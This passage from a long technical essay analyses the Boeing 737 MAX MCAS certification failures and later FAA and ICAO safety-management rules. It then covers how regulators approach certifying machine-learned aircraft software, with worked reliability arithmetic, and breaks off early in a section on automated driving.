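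Boeing had already built a version of MCAS that relied less on the crew. The version on the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force, used two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. A pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

### How four seconds entered the safety assessment

FAA guidance groups failures by their effect and limits how often each kind may happen.

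| Class | Effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the crew and a smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, perhaps with a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure |

Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, one reason was that Boeing had concluded pilots could react in four seconds or less. Under that classification, MCAS did not need a second sensor.

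An invented failure rate shows how much depended on the pilots. If a sensor falsely indicates a high angle once in a million flight hours, it is well within the limit for a major failure. But if a share *q* of crews respond too slowly to save the aircraft, the false readings cause

0.000001 × *q* crashes per flight hour

To keep this below one in a billion, no more than one crew in 1,000 could fail. Even then, the design would break the rule against single failures.

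The four seconds came from FAA guidance on a "runaway stabiliser", a fault in which the motor keeps moving the stabiliser. Pilots know this fault and have a procedure for it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the FAA's figures for how quickly pilots recognise and react to a malfunction, and noted that pilots may take much longer in real accidents.

The faulty sensor that activated MCAS also created distractions. It set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and it caused incorrect airspeed and altitude readings. The NTSB found that Boeing had not evaluated how this combination of alerts would affect the pilots' choice of procedure. It compared the two accident flights with the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault but landed safely. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

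### A slow reaction in the simulator

On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about recent simulator tests in which two pilots each faced a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn. One pilot, helped by the rest of the crew, dealt with it in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the result catastrophic. "The reaction time was long," the engineer wrote in the email, which Bloomberg obtained and Fortune (2020) quoted.

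The engineer then asked whether to classify the failure as hazardous, assuming pilots who knew about MCAS would react quickly enough, or as catastrophic, assuming some would not.

Two pilots are too few to estimate how many would be slow. One out of two is compatible with anything from about 1% to 99%. But the result is hard to explain if slow pilots are rare. If only one pilot in 1,000 reacted that slowly, the probability of finding at least one among two would be

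1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.002

As with the foggy approaches, Boeing would have needed to test about 3,000 pilots, and find all of them fast enough, to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is too slow. Nobody is likely to run that many simulator sessions for one failure, which is a good argument for fitting a second sensor instead.

Between July 2015 and June 2018, Boeing's engineers issued six versions of an internal "coordination sheet" on what MCAS had to do. Each version listed a typical pilot reaction time of about four seconds and included the finding that a reaction of more than ten seconds had been catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from flying too fast. The engineers issued the last version more than a year after the MAX began carrying passengers.

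The sheets nonetheless classed the failure in this kind of turn as hazardous, provided that pilots were trained to recognise it and worked as a team. Other Boeing employees were trying to avoid such training. In 2013, a group of them agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function, because they feared that calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator sessions, which are expensive for airlines. The hazard classification therefore depended on training that Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid.

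Boeing's handling of the slow reaction also fails most of the working test for formal treatment. The sheets did not state what share of slow pilots would be unacceptable or what anyone should do about them. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was responsible for the design and its certification, but no engineers reported directly to him. He told House Transportation Committee staff that when he approved MCAS, he did not know about the slow reaction, that the system relied on a single sensor, or that it could activate repeatedly. At least four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA prepared, reviewed, approved or received the sheets, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. The finding did get a limited review, since each new version of the sheets gave the engineers a chance to reconsider it, but they repeated it almost word for word.

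### How the redesign kept the old assumption

Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely perform, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. A year before certification, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

1. Early in 2016, Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly close to a stall at lower speeds.
2. On the morning of 30 March 2016, senior managers approved a version of MCAS that could act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.
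3. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign.
4. A new version of the coordination sheet, with the same date, gave the higher limit and repeated the old passage about reaction times.
5. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments to the stabiliser. One engineer asked what would happen if a sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A meeting on 22 June concluded that there was no need to redesign MCAS for sensor faults or to do more flight tests.
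6. Between December 2016 and January 2017, the FAA handed approval of the two main safety analyses covering MCAS to Boeing's own authorised staff. It certified the aircraft in March.

According to Aviation Week, Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments for the new version of MCAS. Pilots' reaction time mattered much more after the change. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, so the longer pilots took to stop a single false activation, the further the stabiliser would have moved.

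| Pilots react after | Original limit of 0.6 degrees | New limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5 degrees | 0.5 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Under the new limit, a pilot who took ten seconds to respond faced more than twice as much stabiliser movement as one who took four, whereas the original limit had kept the movement the same for both. The engineers allowed the larger movement because a stabiliser has less effect at low speed, but an aircraft speeds up once its nose is pointing down.

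The table covers only one activation. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations during development and judged them no worse than a single one. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that this reasoning was in an email and not in the formal certification records.

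Safety managers call the missing step management of change, which means identifying changes that could affect a risk and controlling that risk. It works best if engineers write down what each assumption depends on. Engineers could have noted that the four-second assumption was valid only for pilots trained on MCAS, one activation, and a movement of up to 0.6 degrees. Anyone who raised the limit to 2.5 degrees would then have known to test the reaction time again. The Norwegian offshore standard's "validity envelope" does much the same for simplified explosion calculations.

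### Was the aircraft compliant?

Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA and foreign regulators that MCAS could now act at low speed, and that FAA staff had seen the new version during test flights. It said its experts had considered a faulty sensor and concluded that crews could manage with well-understood techniques. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, defended leaving MCAS out of the training manual, saying pilots should get only the information they need to fly. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

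After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed the certification of MCAS. In a draft it never finalised, the agency found gaps in the information from Boeing but no "noncompliances".

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans, or some of the accompanying safety documents, to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. Separate groups within the FAA had received fragments of the information about MCAS. The FAA and Boeing had 88 "issue papers" on unusual or difficult features of the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS. The reviewers thought the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had fully understood the function.

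These accounts are compatible, because FAA staff could watch MCAS work properly on a test flight without learning what it would do with a broken sensor, or that a pilot had once reacted too slowly in a simulator. Boeing had no specific duty to share that result. The committee concluded that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the rules are at fault.

The committee used stronger language elsewhere, but it wrote that it was difficult to know whether Boeing's actions were intentionally deceptive or reflected poor judgement. It could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about the redesign when he wrote to the FAA. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

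In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA had already ordered airlines to remind pilots of the runaway-stabiliser procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came three months later. The FAA cleared the MAX to return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high-angle event.

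### New duties for manufacturers

The committee's report argued "strongly for a disclosure requirement", as quoted by Business Jet Traveler. Congress created one in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how that system could fail.

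In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider the effect of all the alerts a failure could cause in their safety assessments. It also recommended that experts on human performance help develop better methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond.

In August 2024, the FAA revised its rule on system safety assessments for large aircraft. The rule itself, not just the guidance, now bans designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic. It is also stricter about faults that can stay hidden until a second fault occurs. But it doesn't specify how quickly pilots should be assumed to react. A manufacturer that assumed a four-second response could still class a false activation as major rather than catastrophic, and the ban on single failures would not apply.

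Another rule, which took effect on 28 May 2024, extended Part 5, the US regulation on safety management systems (SMSs), beyond airlines. Part 5 now also covers companies that both design and build an aircraft, engine or propeller, as well as charter operators. Manufacturers that already held the relevant certificates had to submit an implementation plan to the FAA, and existing charter operators have until 28 May 2027 to comply.

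The extended rule gives manufacturers the same duties as airlines to analyse the risks of changes and to notify other organisations of hazards. Boeing would probably have had to tell airlines about pilots' slow reactions to MCAS if someone there had classed them as a hazard rather than an unusual test result.

### What Amendment 2 to Annex 19 adds

International SMS standards had covered manufacturers for longer. These standards are in ICAO's Annex 19, which dates from 2013 and sets out what countries should require. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) contains the latest changes. ICAO's council adopted them on 23 June 2025, and they become applicable on 26 November 2026. Countries have until 26 October to report how their own rules will differ.

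The amendment renames the chapter on safety data "Development of safety intelligence". The old chapter aimed to keep data available. The new one is meant to help countries use it for decisions, in three stages:

- **Safety data** are facts or values from sources such as accident investigations, reports, audits and the monitoring of operations.
- **Safety information** is data that somebody has processed or analysed to make it useful.
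- **Safety intelligence** is what analysts develop from this information to support decisions.

For a fault like the one on the MAX, the data might be repair records for angle-of-attack sensors. An analyst could use them to estimate how often the sensors give false readings, combine that rate with test results on pilots' reactions, and advise a regulator to require a second sensor.

The amendment is firmer about collecting and analysing data than about developing intelligence from it.

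| Provision for countries | Status |
|---|---|
| Collect data by looking for hazards in advance as well as after incidents | Standard |
| Classify reports in line with standard international categories | Standard, previously a recommendation |
| Analyse data by several methods, including for practices that led to good outcomes | Standard |
| Have a strategy for developing safety intelligence | Recommendation |
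| Promote the sharing of safety intelligence among airlines, manufacturers and other companies | Recommendation |

ICAO requires countries to report when they do not meet a standard, but only invites them to report when they do not follow a recommendation. Because a strategy for safety intelligence is only recommended, a country could comply fully without one. ICAO has published a manual on safety intelligence. In its impact assessment, ICAO expects countries to need two to five years to put the chapter into practice, although the chapter applies only 17 months after its adoption.

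The amendment also requires countries to document how they manage the risks they identify nationally and to evaluate whether their actions worked. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a set of slides, lists the documentation requirement as a recommendation upgraded to a standard. The amendment adds a recommendation that countries manage the risks of their own changes, as companies already must. Countries may also extend SMS requirements to other businesses, such as the ground handlers who would drive the loading truck in the fog.

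For manufacturers, the amended text includes hazards at the interfaces between organisations, such as the gap between what Boeing's engineers knew and what the airlines taught their pilots. The text also recommends considering human performance when setting up an SMS. But Annex 19 still defines safety risk by "predicted probability and severity" and, like Part 5, leaves out how strong the knowledge behind the prediction is.

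### When a hazard has no precedent

Much of the data for safety intelligence comes from reports by pilots and mechanics. In the US, NASA has run a confidential system for these reports since 1976. It removes names before sharing reports, and the FAA generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly. Annex 19 also bars authorities from using voluntary reports to discipline or sue people, with exceptions for cases such as gross negligence or where the courts need the information. It only recommends the same protection for mandatory reports.

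Reporting systems depend on what people can recognise. Before the Lion Air crash, most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, so they could not have named it in a report. After the crash, a US pilot used NASA's reporting system to complain that the MAX's manual was badly inadequate.

The evening before the crash, the same Lion Air aircraft had repeated false activations on another flight. The crew stopped them with the cutout switches, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings in the maintenance log, but did not mention the stall warning or the stabiliser. Mechanics worked on the faults he had described, and the aircraft left again in the morning. The amendment's standard on studying good outcomes would fit that flight, because its crew had found a way to save the aircraft, but the log did not record their success, so nobody could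 have analysed it before looking at the flight recorder.

Many airlines routinely download flight data and search it for values outside set limits, such as an excessive approach speed. This flight-data monitoring can catch events that pilots did not notice or preferred not to report, but an analyst has to decide what to search for. A search for repeated nose-down movements of the stabiliser against the pilots' commands would have found the earlier Lion Air flight, but few airlines had a reason to write such a search before October 2018.

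Rare events also need a lot of flights. If a fault occurs once in a million flights, an airline with 100,000 flights a year has a probability of about

1 − e⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 0.10

of seeing it in a given year. Ten such airlines that share their data have a probability of 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63. This is a strong argument for sharing, but the first event they find may be a crash. The MAX had been carrying passengers for only 17 months when Lion Air flight 610 went down.

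Boeing's simulator result was almost six years old by then. When a hazard has not yet appeared in service, the earliest evidence is likely to come from the manufacturer's own tests. Amendment 2 lists safety studies among the sources of data, but its new chapter places duties on countries and does not require manufacturers to hand over their simulator results.

### Does an SMS reduce accidents?

Researchers have found it hard to show that safety management systems prevent accidents. Robson and colleagues (2007), in *The effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, reviewed studies of workplace systems in any industry. They found 13 of acceptable quality and rated only one of those highly. The results were mostly favourable, but the reviewers considered the evidence too weak to recommend for or against such systems.

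Matthew Thomas was somewhat more positive in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems* (2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. He concluded that SMSs appear to reduce accidents in high-hazard industries, but he found few good studies and could not tell which parts of an SMS made the difference.

Studies of safety management systems (SMS) usually compare companies that have an SMS with companies that do not, or one company before and after it introduced one. In the first design, a well-run company may adopt an SMS early and also have fewer accidents for other reasons. In the second, the company may introduce new aircraft or better training at the same time as the SMS.

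Fatal accidents are also too rare for a single airline to measure the effect of its SMS. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and a rate of one fatal accident per five million flights would expect one fatal accident in ten years. Its chance of having none in that time would be e⁻¹, or 37%. If an SMS halved the accident rate, that chance would rise to e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%. Ten years without a fatal accident would therefore be only weak evidence that the SMS had worked.

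Boeing's SMS gives some support to the complaint that such systems can mainly produce documents. Boeing introduced it voluntarily after the crashes. An expert panel that Congress called for in the 2020 Act conducted more than 250 interviews and reviewed over 4,000 pages of company documents. Its February 2024 report found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety, and said Boeing's procedures did not ensure that all employees understood their role in the SMS. A month before the report, a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

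Researchers can learn from interviews and documents that employees do not understand a system, but not how many accidents a better one would prevent. They could learn more from events common enough to count. For example, they could sample the hazards a manufacturer has recorded and check how many led to a test, a design change or a signed decision to accept the risk. The slow reaction to MCAS would appear in such a sample as one hazard, recorded six times, with no follow-up test.

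## Certifying machine-learned software for aircraft

MCAS was conventional software, and it met its requirements on both accident flights. The mistake was in the requirements, which allowed it to push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Aircraft manufacturers have a thorough method for checking that software meets its requirements, but it offers little protection against bad requirements and hardly works for neural networks.

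### From requirement to code to test

The method comes from DO-178C, a standard that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept for aircraft software. Suppose the crew must get a warning if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer writes a line of code that compares the height with 500 and checks the gear's position. Testers try 499 and 501 feet with the gear up, then 499 feet with the gear down. A written record links the requirement, the code and the tests, so an auditor can trace any one of them to the other two.

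Testers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. If no test runs a line, either a test is missing or the line serves no requirement and should not be there.

The amount of this work a company must do depends on the worst effect a failure could have. Software whose failure could be catastrophic gets development assurance level (DAL) A. Levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor effects. None of these levels assigns the software a failure probability. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the software standards deliberately avoid such figures and rely on a rigorous process for finding and correcting errors. Manufacturers have applied numerical limits, such as one in a billion per flight hour, only to hardware components.

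### Why a trained network breaks the chain

Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera to recognise the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. Engineers cannot write down every combination of pixels that makes up such a sign in rain, at dusk or half hidden by a truck, so they train a neural network on labelled images. These images largely take the place of a written requirement. If none of them shows a sign covered in snow, the requirement omits that case, and no document records the omission.

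An auditor cannot trace a single value set in training to the requirement it serves, because each value contributes to a great many answers. Test coverage becomes useless too. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give 100% coverage, because every image passes through the whole network. Testers could therefore reach full coverage without ever trying a sign at night.

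Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, examined the problem together in SAE's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The two bodies concluded, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, that existing methods were not enough on their own. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* attributes the difficulty to systems gaining their abilities "by learning rather than design", without the engineering principles that normally guide a designer.

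### Learning assurance

EASA's answer is learning assurance, a set of planned steps meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The network must also perform well enough on inputs it has not seen before. For the sign detector, the main steps might look like this, with invented details:

1. **Operational design domain.** The engineers state the conditions in which the detector is meant to work, such as taxiing at up to 30 knots, by day or night, in visibility above 300 metres, at a list of airports.
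2. **Data requirements.** They decide how many images they need of each condition, including wet signs at night, and check that the images are complete and the labels correct. They keep separate images for training, for tuning and for the final test.
3. **Training.** They record the data, settings and tools behind each version, so that they can trace an error back to its source.
4. **Verification.** They test the network on independent images and put a numerical bound on how much worse it may do on new images than on those used in training. They also try small disturbances, such as a raindrop on the lens.
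5. **Installation.** Engineers train the network on powerful computers, but it has to run on a small one in the aircraft. They must show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. **Monitoring in use.** The aircraft records data that the company can use to detect declining performance and investigators can use after an accident.

The first two steps matter most for known uncertainties. An engineer who doubts that the detector works in thick fog can set a visibility limit or require more images of fog. But people define the domain in their own terms, such as fog and darkness, while the network may depend on something nobody thought to list, such as the brand of lamp inside the sign. Pai treats failures on odd inputs as evidence that the engineers defined the domain badly. This rightly holds the engineers responsible, but it doesn't help them find the factors they missed.

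### Where the rules stood in late 2026

| Document | What it is | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper on AI | Guidance | Issue 2 appeared in March 2024; EASA took comments on a proposed Issue 3 until 12 August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed European specifications | Comments closed in March 2026; in September EASA had still to respond to them |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Joint SAE and EUROCAE standard | Still under development in June 2026 |
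| FAA roadmap | Strategy | First version in 2024; the FAA handles applications case by case |

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that responds to the EU's AI Act with a general framework for using AI safely in aviation. It covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to fit the framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation. That proposal was still to come when EASA held its AI conference in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The concept paper has advanced faster than the rules, and EASA (2026) extended its proposed third issue to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations where no person is present.

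The joint standard is meant to do for learned systems what DO-178C does for ordinary software. SAE and EUROCAE set up its committee in 2019. A ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

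The FAA prefers to learn from real applications before it writes general rules. Its first example came from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins replaced a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the network's advice, so the function is only DAL D. Collins described the network's design, conditions of use, data, training and tests, and the FAA approved an "issue paper" setting out how such evidence could meet its existing rules.

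The draft standard goes no higher than DAL C, and EASA will not initially accept learned components at levels A or B. A learned system may therefore give advice or add a layer of protection, but it may not perform a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The FAA's more basic concern is that the draft concentrates on how a company develops a network, while the agency wants to evaluate the network that will actually fly. It expects applicants to measure properties such as the network's expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for manufacturers, worry that companies will have to certify the same product in two ways. The disagreement is also technical, because a careful development process does not produce a failure rate and measurement has a limit of its own.

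### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of trials. The probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, engineers need enough trials to bring this down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For a failure probability below one in 100,000, the engineers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 474,000 trials in total, with no further failures.

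The trials must be independent, so 100 images of one sign taken from the same taxiing aircraft count as little more than one trial. They must also be representative, with difficult conditions coming up as often as they do in service.

The next table applies the same rule to flight hours, for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Effect of failure | Limit per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the fleet |
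|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

EASA stops at level C because it has little experience of learned systems in service and no accepted way to assure them at higher levels. The cut-off is also about where testing stops being practical.

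A manufacturer could run three billion hours in a simulator, but the result would depend on whether the simulator included every dangerous condition that occurs at least once per billion hours, and nobody has enough real flight hours to check that. Conventional software has never passed such a test either. Regulators accept it at level A because engineers can inspect its logic and trace it to requirements, and both checks are weaker for a neural network.

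Retraining resets the trial count to zero, as it did for the loading truck's camera. A team that runs 1,000 independent trials a day needs 300 days to reach 300,000, but a version that lasts a month gets only about 30,000, enough to show a failure probability below one in 10,000. Rerunning the old test images is quick, but if the developers have adjusted the network until it passes them, the results no longer show how it handles new images.

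The team can carry over some evidence from the old version by comparing its answers with the new version's. The new version can be wrong where the old one was right only if their answers differ, so its failure probability can exceed the old version's by at most the probability that they disagree. Nobody has to label the images for this comparison, but showing that the versions disagree less than once in 100,000 images still takes 300,000 images without a disagreement. A retrained network that passed this test would be so similar to the old one that there would have been little reason to retrain it.

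### An emergency-braking system, from system target to network

The arithmetic is more manageable for less dangerous failures. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, derived a network's performance requirements from the safety target for a complete system. His example is an aircraft emergency-braking system that uses a camera to look for No Entry signs during taxiing and alerts the crew when it detects one. Because the pilots' lookout remains the main protection, a failed alert counts as minor, with a probability limit of one in 1,000 per flight hour.

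An earlier analysis had divided this limit among the parts of the system and allowed the sign detector to fail 0.0004 times per flight. Because an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, Pai used half that figure, 0.0002, as the highest acceptable probability of missing a sign.

The detector has little time. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot takes three seconds to react, and another 20 metres while braking. If detection starts 85 metres from the sign, about 19 metres remain, or 1.2 seconds. In that time the network examines 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses it in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

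Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ for i = 7 to 12 ≈ 0.00005

This is a quarter of the limit. The network could miss about 12.4% of images before the system reached 0.0002. Using 12 images can therefore allow the system to meet the target even if the network would be far too unreliable as a safety device with only one.

Pai set the requirement at 10% and calculated how many test images would keep the measured miss rate close enough to the true one. He set the largest acceptable error at 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and allowed a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding it. He needed 26,393 independent samples, according to a standard inequality that holds for any distribution of images.

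The weak point is the assumption that the 12 images are independent, since they show nearly the same scene. Suppose the network usually misses 5% of images, but low sun makes it miss all 12 on one approach in 1,000. Its average miss rate is about 5.1%, roughly half of what Pai allows. Yet the system fails on at least one approach in 1,000, five times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but replies that he assumes independence only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify with realistic sequences. This is a fair defence as long as engineers also test the requirement for the whole detector. To show that the detector misses fewer than 0.02% of signs, they need 15,000 (3/0.0002) independent approaches without a failure. If the 26,393 images came from 12-image sequences, they would cover only about 2,200 approaches and could show only that the detector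 misses fewer than 0.14% of signs.

An average can also hide where failures happen. A frozen network gives the same answer whenever it gets the same image, so it may have trouble with some signs every time. If the detector missed only the sign at one airport, but missed it every time, and one in 5,000 sign encounters took place there, the average miss rate would be exactly 0.0002, even though the system would give crews taxiing past that sign no protection.

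Pai leaves out false alarms and other signs that resemble a No Entry sign, and he notes that this makes his requirements too optimistic. His method is still useful because developers can use it to identify which miss rate matters and why. Without it, a team might reach 95% accuracy without knowing whether the aircraft needs 80% or 99.99%.

### Adding a monitor and a backup

Pai's detector is a single chain of parts, so it fails if any one of them fails. A manufacturer can set weaker requirements for the network by adding a monitor that checks its output during operation and a backup that takes over when the output fails the check.

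Suppose a network estimates a landing aircraft's position from camera images, and a dangerous error may go uncorrected in at most one landing in 10 million. To show that the network alone meets this limit, the manufacturer needs 30 million landings without such an error. The manufacturer adds a monitor that compares the network's estimate with the radio altimeter and satellite navigation. If they differ by more than 10 metres, the aircraft breaks off the landing and climbs away (a go-around). The monitor can be much less precise than the network because it only has to catch large errors.

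If the monitor misses one dangerous error in 1,000, and a go-around itself goes dangerously wrong once in 10,000 times, the network may make a dangerous error with probability *e*, where

e × (0.001 + 0.0001) = 0.0000001, so e ≈ 0.00009

or once in 11,000 landings. The manufacturer now needs only about 33,000 landings without a dangerous error from the network.

It also has to show that the monitor misses fewer than one error in 1,000, which means testing it on 3,000 dangerous errors and catching them all. If the network made one such error in every 11,000 landings, the engineers would need 33 million landings to collect that many, slightly more than they would need without the monitor. The monitor therefore reduces the number of test landings only if they can establish its reliability in another way. Here they can, because the monitor is a few lines of conventional code. They can trace it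 to its requirements, test it on thousands of invented errors, and take the failure rates of the altimeter and satellite receiver from service records.

These figures assume that whatever causes the network's error does not also affect the monitor. For example, low sun could blind both if they used the same camera. If a shared cause defeats the monitor in 5% of the network's errors, which nuclear analysts would call a beta factor of 5%, the monitor misses about 51 errors in 1,000 rather than one. The network must then make a dangerous error no more than once in about 500,000 landings, so the manufacturer needs 1.5 million trials instead of 33,000.

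The monitor can also be too sensitive. If it rejects one good estimate in 100, unnecessary go-arounds go wrong in

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

of landings, or one in a million. That is ten times the limit before the network has made a single mistake.

A human pilot is the most common backup, and as the MAX showed, designers can easily overestimate the pilot. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advised regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Regulators are also cautious about giving credit for the design surrounding a network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower a network's assurance level simply because the network is part of a larger system, and that the FAA did not allow Collins a lower level on those grounds either.

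### Frozen networks first

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The FAA's first approvals will be for learned AI. The SAE and EUROCAE draft and EASA's initial policy also cover only networks trained in advance on labelled examples.

Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, interviewed ten experts in aviation safety or AI, eight of them in Europe. They report that airborne software may collect data during a flight, but that developers can use this data to change the software only through further development and recertification. One interviewee explained that every round of training can create new hazards. Another saw a "deep paradox" in certifying a system in advance when its behaviour is meant to evolve.

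The statistics support them. If 500 aircraft each learned from their own flights, an airline would soon operate 500 different networks, and 300,000 trials of the original would provide little evidence about any of those networks. Investigators would also struggle to reproduce an error if the network had changed since making it.

It is also unclear what the network would learn from, because nobody labels images during taxiing. It would have to rely on its own outputs or on what the pilots did. If a pilot braked for a baggage cart, the network might learn to detect a sign where there was none. Several interviewees pointed out that flight data come mostly from normal operations. A network that trains on ordinary flights for months can get worse at rare cases it once handled well.

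One interviewee was more confident about certification and compared a learned component to a light bulb, which has a known average time to failure. The comparison works for average failure rates, but light bulbs fail independently of one another, while every aircraft with the same network will make the same mistake given the same image.

Freezing a network removes one uncertainty, because everyone knows which version is flying. It also lets the network build up a service record. Hayes and Skogstad cite John Downer's argument that aircraft are reliable because their designs change little while they accumulate a great many flight hours. Regulators in the study feared that developers would replace each version before anyone had time to see how it performed in service.

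### The airport changes anyway

Drift can still make a frozen network less reliable, for example if an airport replaces its painted signs with illuminated ones. Pai warns that such changes can alter the miss rate, and that the calculation is valid only while engineers expect conditions to remain stable. Drift is the best argument for learning in flight, since a network that kept learning could adjust to the new signs within days instead of waiting for a new release.

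Monitoring can deal with much of this drift if the company measures something that happens often. An airline with 100,000 flights a year passes about 200,000 signs, and at Pai's limit the braking system would miss about 40 of them. If that number doubled, the airline might need months to be sure. The miss rate for single images would show a change much sooner. The airline collects about 46,000 images of signs each week, so a rise from 5% to 8% would be clear within a week, even though images from the same approach are similar.

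The airline needs a map of the signs to count the misses, because the network cannot report a sign it did not detect. It should also keep a separate count for each sign, because an overall average would hide a sign that the network always misses.

EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage data drift after deployment, but gives no threshold. Under the working test for formal treatment, the airline would need to set a limit, such as 10% missed images at any one airport, and name someone to check the counts every month. If the network exceeded the limit, crews would switch the system off at that airport and rely on their own lookout, which was always the main protection. The manufacturer could then retrain the network with images of the new signs, but would have to count the new version's trials from zero.

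## Automated driving and software that keeps changing

Aviation regulators intend to begin with frozen networks in jobs where a failure does limited harm, but learned software already drives cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities and regularly replaces the software across its fleet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, investigates defects and oversees recalls, in which manufacturers must correct them, but it does not approve this software in advance.

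In August 2025, Waymo released software that could cause its cars to drive past school buses while children were getting on or off. The company released a fix in November, but the violations continued. The car industry has methods for finding such faults before release and for detecting when a fix has not worked.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the conditions. For example, a working camera may fail to detect the folding stop sign on the side of a bus against a low sun. In the standard's terms, the low sun is a triggering condition and the camera's weakness is a functional insufficiency.

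Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they know of them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. The examples here are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
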